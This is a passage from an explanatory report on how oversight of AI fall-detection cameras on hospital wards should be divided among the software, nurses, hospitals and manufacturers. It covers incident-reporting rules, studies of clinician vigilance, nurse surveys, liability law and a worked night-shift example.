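| Incident reports | Manufacturer reports now. Hospital also has duties under the AI Act from 2028 | Hospital and manufacturer both report | Manufacturer reports to the MHRA, and the hospital notifies serious harm through NHS or CQC systems |

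The 2028 entries apply to products that go on sale, or whose design changes significantly, after the rules start. Some EU countries already require hospitals to report device incidents under national law.

None of the three regimes clearly requires a log of everything an investigator would want to know. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, but does not specify that the log must show who muted an alert or when a nurse reached the patient. Video may not supply these details either. In North Staffordshire, Oxevision deletes clear video after 24 hours unless someone requests it for an investigation, so the recording may be gone before anyone realises it matters.

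If the camera misses a fall and the patient breaks her hip, an American hospital that believes the device may have caused or contributed to the serious injury must tell the manufacturer within ten working days. If the patient dies, it must also tell the FDA. The manufacturer usually has 30 days to report to the FDA. In the EU and Great Britain, the manufacturer generally has 15 days to report a serious incident, or ten if the patient has died.

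It is less clear whether the missed fall counts as a reportable incident. If the manufacturer states that its software detects 90% of falls, it could argue that missing one in ten is not a malfunction and that the patient would have fallen anyway. American rules include harm from user error, such as a nurse muting the alerts, while European rules cover such errors mainly when the device's design contributed to them. A hospital that wants to learn from missed falls would therefore have to record all of them itself, including those that the law does not require anyone to report.

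## How should oversight be divided between the system, staff, hospitals and manufacturers?

Each task in overseeing a monitoring system should go to whoever can see the problem and act on it. Nurses should assess and help the patients they can reach. The hospital should be responsible for staffing, settings and the search for missed events, and the manufacturer for how the product fails and for telling hospitals about it. A nurse cannot be the final safeguard when the software misses an event, because there is no output to review. No study appears to have compared ways of dividing these tasks on wards with cameras, so the argument relies largely on reasoning and on evidence from other kinds of medical AI.

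### Who can do what?

Oversight involves at least eight tasks:

| Task | Who or what is best placed | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | The software, which covers every monitored room at once, backed up by nurses on their rounds | A camera cannot see through a curtain, and a nurse sees only the room she is in |
| Raising an alert | The software, at a threshold that the hospital sets | A threshold that suits one patient may be wrong for the next |
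| Verifying an alert | A virtual sitter, who can open the video in seconds, or a nurse, who can examine the patient | The sitter cannot touch the patient, and the nurse may have to leave someone else |
| Responding | A nurse or healthcare assistant on the ward | Everyone may already be with other patients |
| Noticing a missed event | A nurse who looks in without an alert, and later the hospital, which can compare incident reports with video | Staff may not report the event, and nobody can review all the video |
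| Switching the system off | A nurse for one camera, the hospital for a ward, the manufacturer for a faulty software version | A nurse cannot tell whether a fault affects other wards |
| Checking performance over time | The hospital for its own wards, the manufacturer across all its customers | One ward has too few falls to reveal a moderate loss of accuracy |
| Answering for harm | The person or organisation that controlled the cause | The cause may be hard to prove |

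The nurse on duty helps with most of these tasks, but she usually cannot change the staffing, the threshold or the software. A policy that makes her responsible for the whole system therefore holds her accountable for things she cannot control.

Developers, clinicians, regulators and patients should share responsibility for AI, according to a report from a summit held by the medical journal *JAMA* (summarised in Stanford Medicine, 2025). Sharing responsibility is sensible, but each group needs specific tasks. Otherwise, they can all assume that someone else is checking.

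### The case for the clinician's final say

Official guidance mostly leaves the final judgement with the clinician. In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) note that the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI output before anyone acts on it.

The best argument for this is that a clinician can see things the software cannot. In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, describes an elderly woman with very low blood pressure whom an AI system had flagged for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The charge nurse told him to give her intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone and refused, because her failing kidneys might not cope and the fluid could end up in her lungs. A doctor overheard the argument and changed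 the treatment. This is Hart's account, and the hospital said it could not comment on a specific case.

Accountability is another argument. A patient can ask a nurse to explain her decision and can complain about her to a regulator, but can't do either with a fall detector. Participants in the focus groups reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Eating Disorder Treatment* agreed that AI should support clinical reasoning without replacing it, although some thought that AI might outperform people at certain tasks.

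Hart's story also shows a weakness in this position. His judgement protected the patient only because a doctor agreed with him. A nurse with the final say has little real authority if her manager treats a refusal as disobedience.

### Why the hospital has to answer for more

W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues that most clinicians have neither the time nor the expertise to evaluate medical AI. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), he wants hospitals and regulators to give clinicians limited, clearly defined roles and support them with training and continuous monitoring. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, also warn against relying on clinicians' vigilance to keep AI safe.

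A recent experiment supports them. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 people to classify 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. More than a third were final-year medical students and the rest were doctors. The researchers told the participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then lowered its accuracy in stages, from 90% on the first ten recordings to 60% on the next ten, 50% on the third ten and 0% on the last ten.

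The participants' own accuracy dropped from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Only six of the 48 reported noticing that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did even when the researchers asked directly about changes. Half of the participants had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, but this did not help. They were right 52% of the time in the last block, compared with 65% for the others.

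The experiment did not test ward monitoring, and an AI that is wrong every time is an extreme case. But the participants could replay each recording as often as they liked, so they had the evidence to catch the AI's mistakes, unlike a nurse whose camera has missed a fall in another room. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed than busy doctors to detect malfunctions, because they can track results across many patients.

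The hospital also decides how many nurses work at night, which rooms have cameras and how many alerts reach each phone, so it should be responsible for the results. The main objection is that small or poorly funded hospitals often lack the staff to test AI themselves, as Price notes. A hospital that cannot measure missed events needs help from the manufacturer or a larger hospital. Without that help, it has a good reason not to let the cameras replace any checks.

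### How much should fall to the manufacturer?

The manufacturer knows best how its product fails, and it can learn about new kinds of failure faster than any hospital can. The illustrative 30-patient ward used earlier has a fall about every 26 days. A company with cameras on 100 such wards could learn from about 27 falls in a week, as many as one ward would have in nearly two years. This works only if hospitals share their incident reports, because the company's alert records leave out the falls its software missed.

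The manufacturer also controls things that nurses and hospitals cannot change, such as whether the screen shows that a curtain is blocking the camera. A company that knows its software misses patients sliding slowly out of bed should tell hospitals so clearly before the sale, and again if an update makes the problem worse. This goes further than the position of Oxevision's manufacturer, which says it does not tell hospitals how to use the system.

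But making the manufacturer pay for every missed fall could lead it to lower the alert threshold, since that would be the cheapest way to miss fewer falls, and nurses would have to deal with the extra false alerts. It would be better to hold the manufacturer responsible for its published sensitivity and false-alert rate at each threshold, and the hospital responsible for which threshold it chose.

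### Could the software take over some checks?

In the long term, Price would like some medical AI to work without constant supervision by clinicians. He argues that the FDA and medical organisations should test how well AI performs with very little human oversight, and that experts should then audit random samples of its work.

The strongest argument for this is that human involvement can make results worse. In the first block of the heart experiment, the AI was right 90% of the time, but the people using it were right only 81%. Human checks on a ward also leave gaps between rounds, when a working camera could still send an alert.

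But the comparison has to cover everything a nurse does during a check. A nurse who goes in to count breaths also notices a full urine bag or a frightened patient, and a camera could not replace a conversation with a suicidal patient. In Eindhoven, the camera gave no breathing rate 41% of the time. For a stable, sleeping patient, a camera could reasonably replace the breath count if a trial showed that patients came to no more harm, and if the system called a nurse whenever it had no reading. No ward camera appears to have passed such a trial yet.

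The software could also back up staff. *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* contrasts AI that people must watch constantly with AI that helps people pay attention and catch mistakes. On a ward, the system could remind staff when nobody had entered a patient's room for an hour. If the reminder failed, nurses would still be doing their rounds. The drawback is that the system would have to track staff.

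### What can a "human in the loop" actually check?

"Human in the loop" means a person reviews an AI's output before it takes effect. The phrase does not specify how much output each person reviews or what other duties they have.

Suppose a night nurse has 15 patients. Medication, call bells, help with the toilet and notes take 40 minutes of each hour, and checking on every patient takes another 15 minutes. That leaves five minutes, enough to respond to three false alerts at a minute and a half each. If each patient triggers a false alert every 90 minutes, she gets ten an hour. She can answer them all only by cutting her rounds to five minutes, which leaves ten patients unchecked that hour.

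The fall detector on the illustrative ward does much better. Its 43 false alerts a day amount to less than one an hour for each of two nurses, which they could manage. But nurses also have to respond to other alerts. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente in California, told Scientific American that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team are false, yet hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every one. This takes them away from patients they already know are at high risk. Kaiser said that its tools support clinicians, that care teams make the decisions, and that it tests and monitors the systems. However, the policy limits those decisions, because nurses must evaluate each alert even when they think another patient needs them more.

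A virtual sitter who spent 15 seconds on each clip could verify 240 alerts an hour if she did nothing else, compared with 40 for a nurse who had to walk to each patient. But she also has to watch the other patients. Looking at 12 screens for five seconds each takes a minute. In LookDeep's small sample, patients fell a median of 18 seconds after leaving the bed. Without alerts, she would have about a 38% chance of seeing any part of an 18-second event ((18 + 5) ÷ 60). Alerts would help a great deal, but checking 60 an hour would take 15 minutes, during which nobody would be watching the other 11 patients.

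When the software misses an event, neither of them reviews it. Only checks made without an alert would change this, because extra reviewers of alerts would still see only the events that the software flags.

The time spent on a review is also a poor test of whether it is genuine. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* points out that a reviewer may take a long time and still approve the output uncritically, and that a good review can be quick.

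### What nurses report

In November 2026 the AI Now Institute, an American policy research centre that is often critical of the AI industry, published *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report on nurses' experience of AI. Wells and Park found that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested tools without telling them who is responsible when a tool makes an error. They open with a fictional nurse whose shift combines real nurses' experiences. While she is checking one patient, a virtual nurse whose name and location she never learns sends her to another patient, who is at risk of falling.

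According to El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026), Wells and Park held eight focus groups with 16 nurses from six states, followed by a workshop with about 60. All the participants belonged to National Nurses United, a union that has campaigned against how hospitals use AI. Wells and Park say they cannot tell how common the nurses' experiences are. None of the nurses interviewed had used Oxevision, so the section on it in Wells and Park's report does not draw on the nurses' experience.

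Alex, a nurse in Nevada, said his hospital had replaced bedside sitters with one remote worker who watched patients in five facilities. He thought the worker was in Oregon, and did not know how many patients that person was watching. Without this number, bedside nurses cannot judge how much to rely on the remote worker. A hospital could cheaply show the number on the ward's screen.

The report also covers Timpani, software that schedules nurses at more than 130 hospitals run by HCA Healthcare. Scheduling matters for monitoring because alerts are useless if nobody is there to answer them. A psychiatric nurse in Missouri said that nobody at his facility could change the schedule. HCA replied that its nursing leaders can override it when patients need care, and that 16 union members are not a reasonable measure of the software's effects. WUSF's *HCA nurses protest at Tampa tech firm* (2026)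 describes a union survey of 256 Timpani users that linked the software to understaffed shifts. The union was already campaigning against the software, so the survey is weak evidence of how often this happens. HCA could settle much of the argument by publishing planned and actual staffing for each shift.

A wider survey suggests that many nurses are afraid to overrule AI. Black Book Research polled 202 nurses in August 2026 about AI in their hospitals, including risk alerts, staffing software and patient records. TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI* reports that:

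- 65% felt that at least one AI system was watching or tracking them;
- 51% said their employer used data from AI in performance reviews or coaching;
- 49% used workarounds to reduce alerts;
- 38% felt safe overriding AI;
- 33% were less willing to report a near miss.

The survey was small and did not ask specifically about ward cameras. Still, the last figure is worrying for any hospital that plans to find missed falls through incident reports. If nurses fear that a report will count against them, the hospital may conclude that its cameras miss fewer falls than they do.

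Performance targets can add to the pressure. In CalMatters' *Kaiser nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care — worse* (2026), nurses on Kaiser's telephone advice lines said managers criticised them for calls longer than 15 minutes. Kaiser denied using average call times to assess performance. A similar target for answering ward alerts could encourage nurses to leave the patient in front of them and rush to a screen.

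Recording also changes how people work. *Who Is in the Room?* (De Masi, Manzano and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which clinicians cleaned their hands 3.75 times an hour when observed and 1.48 times otherwise. De Masi and colleagues warn that clinicians being recorded may also avoid unusual decisions that are right for the patient. They argue that the effect depends on who controls the footage. For example, nurses might use a video to learn from a missed fall, while managers might search it for someone to discipline.

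### The hospital leaders' case

Hospitals say AI helps nurses work more efficiently and relieves burnout and understaffing, according to The Independent's *AI nurses*. In *Why some nurses see AI as workplace ‘surveillance’*, the Michigan Health & Hospital Association told Becker's Hospital Review that its members use AI mainly to improve patients' outcomes, and disagreed that AI is a tool for monitoring staff.

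They have some good arguments. A hospital with too few nurses cannot put a sitter beside every confused patient, and one person watching 12 patients may be better than nobody. Many nurses also see benefits. TechTarget's *Less than half of nurses are using AI, despite interest* reports on an Elsevier survey of clinicians in 118 countries, in which 53% of the 692 nurses said AI tools gave them more choice. But only 51% said their organisation provided adequate governance of AI, and only 46% said it provided adequate training.

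The most persuasive evidence that hospitals can oversee these tools comes from UC Davis Health in California, which tried BioButton, a sensor worn on the chest, on a bone marrow transplant unit. The hospital kept its existing monitors running during the pilot, so it could compare the two without making patients depend on the new device. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative there, told Scientific American that BioButton's alerts were vague and that nurses caught deterioration in the sickest patients much faster. After about a year, the hospital decided against the device because the alerts offered no clear advantage.

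Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, now advises hospitals to consult nurses before doctors when they build AI tools. Nurses know, for example, that an alert during the evening medication round will probably go unanswered.

### Does nominal oversight move the blame?

Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher on technology and society, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for a failure in an automated system that they had little control over. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that while a car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash, a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest human operator.

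One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, although designers had left out the indicator and managers had ignored clogged filters. A ward screen that stays green when a curtain blocks the camera would put a nurse in a similar position.

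Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) make the related argument, in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, that a clinician may absorb legal liability for AI recommendations she cannot fully understand or control. Lawton runs clinical AI for an NHS trust and declares his own potential liability as an interest.

One reply is that operators sometimes do make serious mistakes. Elish accepts this about Three Mile Island, and a nurse who mutes a monitor and tells nobody has contributed to any harm that follows. But investigators should also ask why the product allowed an indefinite mute and how many alerts she had received. Another is that employers usually pay the damages. But Lawton and colleagues point out that an employer is liable for its staff only if someone is found to be at fault, and that clinicians involved in a patient's injury can suffer depression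 and post-traumatic stress. A third is that clinicians should accept responsibility for decisions they really control. Lawton and colleagues agree, and suggest designing AI to inform a discussion between clinician and patient, so that the clinician does more than accept or reject a recommendation.

There is a real risk that hospitals or courts will unfairly blame nurses for AI errors, but the argument does not show how often this happens. Elish's examples come from nuclear power and transport, and Lawton and colleagues analyse the law without counting cases.

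### Who would be liable for a missed fall?

No reported court decision appears to deal with a ward camera that missed a fall, so lawyers have to reason from older law. In England and Wales, a patient would most easily sue the hospital over the nurse's negligence. Lawton and colleagues explain that this requires less evidence than a claim against the software company, in which the patient has to identify a defect and prove that it caused the harm. Proving this for a complex AI system may require expensive experts.

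The main product liability law there, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, makes such claims harder still. Software supplied without hardware appears not to count as a product. A ceiling camera with built-in software should count, but whether a product is defective depends on its state when supplied, so the Act might not cover a fault introduced by a later update. The EU has since adopted a directive that treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

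A patient can also sue a hospital for its own failings, such as poor staff training. *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* suggests that healthcare organisations may share liability if they use untested tools or provide too little oversight. For a missed fall, a claim based on the hospital's failings fits the facts better than one based on a single nurse's mistake, because the hospital decided how many patients she had.

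Lawton and colleagues cite *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority*, in which a junior doctor put a catheter in the wrong blood vessel of a premature baby. He asked a senior colleague to check it, but the colleague missed the mistake. The Court of Appeal held that the junior doctor had not been negligent because he had asked for that check. The case does not settle whether a court would treat software like a senior colleague and give similar protection to a nurse who relied on a camera.

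*Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* describes a simpler rule, under which the developer is liable for an autonomous tool that staff use correctly, and the clinician is liable when using an assistive one. But a manufacturer can call a fall detector assistive even if nobody else is watching the patient. The label should depend on how the hospital uses the product. If the hospital has removed the human check with the manufacturer's approval, both the hospital and the manufacturer should be responsible for the result.

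Liability also affects how staff behave. *Why care resists coding* cites a warning that clinicians may follow AI to avoid legal trouble, whether or not they believe the AI is right. A nurse who expects blame for ignoring an alert, but not for missing a round, is likely to put the alert first.

If a court holds a clinician liable, the clinician can ask the software company to contribute, but the company's contract may exclude this. Hospitals should check for such a clause before they buy. Smith and Fotheringham, cited by Lawton and colleagues, propose that clinicians and developers share the risk through insurance. This would compensate patients without a long dispute over fault, though the insurer would need good data on missed events to set premiums.

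### A worked allocation for one ward at night

The illustrative ward has 30 patients and, at night, two nurses and one healthcare assistant. A virtual sitter in another building watches the 12 patients most likely to fall and can open the video from any room where the software raises an alert. The software monitors for risky bed exits and sends about 9.5 true alerts and 43 false ones a day, or just over two alerts an hour. No trial has tested the arrangement below.

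Before the shift, the hospital has chosen the alert threshold, tested it on this ward and set a minimum number of staff. At handover, the nurse in charge names who will do each round and reads out the rooms where the camera is off. Staff look in on every patient once an hour, whether or not there is a camera.

The staff have enough time for this. The rounds take 30 minutes of staff time an hour and the alerts take about seven, assuming a minute and a half for each false alert and ten minutes for each true one. When one person is on a break, the other two have 83 minutes an hour between them for everything else, and they need 80 at the 40 minutes per nurse assumed earlier. One more confused patient could take up the remaining three minutes, so the nurse in charge needs the authority to call for help before anything goes wrong.

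**An ordinary alert.** Two alerts an hour are few enough that the system can send each one to all three phones. The nearest free person accepts the alert and starts walking to the patient, while the sitter opens the video and asks the patient to stay in bed. If the sitter sees that the patient is asleep, she cancels the alert and records why.

Alerts will often overlap. Helping someone to the toilet may take ten minutes, and if alerts came at random, a second would arrive within ten minutes of the first about 31% of the time. Suppose a nurse has answered an alert in room 4 and is supporting the patient on his feet when another alert comes from room 11. She stays because he could fall if she left. The other nurse or the assistant goes to room 11. If neither accepts the alert within ten seconds, the sitter keeps talking to the patient in room 11 and telephones the ward, and whoever is with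 a patient lying safely in bed must go.

If nobody is free to respond, the sitter calls the hospital's night coordinator and logs the alert as "no staff available". The hospital, not the nurse, is accountable for that entry. The ward manager reviews these entries every week. If they keep occurring, the hospital has to add staff or move some patients to a ward where staff can watch them.

**System failure.** At half past three the server stops. Every room on the screen changes to "not monitored", and one alarm sounds on the ward. The nurse in charge starts the backup plan without asking permission. Staff check the 12 high-risk patients every 15 minutes and the other 18 every hour, which takes 66 minutes of staff time an hour. Three people can do this as well as the 80 minutes of other care, but two cannot, so the hospital has to send a fourth person before anyone takes a break. The manufacturer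 finds the cause and warns other hospitals that use the same version.

**A missed fall.** On the two o'clock round, the assistant finds a patient on the floor of room 9. There has been no alert. After helping the patient, staff report the fall, and the hospital works out who should answer for the delay:

| What the records show | Who should answer |
|---|---|
| A curtain blocked the camera, but the screen showed the room as monitored | The manufacturer |
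| An update had made the software worse at detecting falls, and the manufacturer had not warned the hospital | The manufacturer |
| The hospital had raised the alert threshold without testing it | The hospital |
| The one o'clock round did not take place because all three staff were with other patients | The hospital |
| A nurse was free at one o'clock and skipped the round | The nurse, and also the hospital if managers knew that staff often skipped rounds |
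| The software missed the fall at its published miss rate, and staff made every round | The hospital, if it had relied on the camera more than that rate justified. Otherwise possibly nobody |

The hospital needs evidence to tell these cases apart. Some systems delete clear video after 24 hours, so the night coordinator should save the video, the alert log and the record of rounds before the shift ends.
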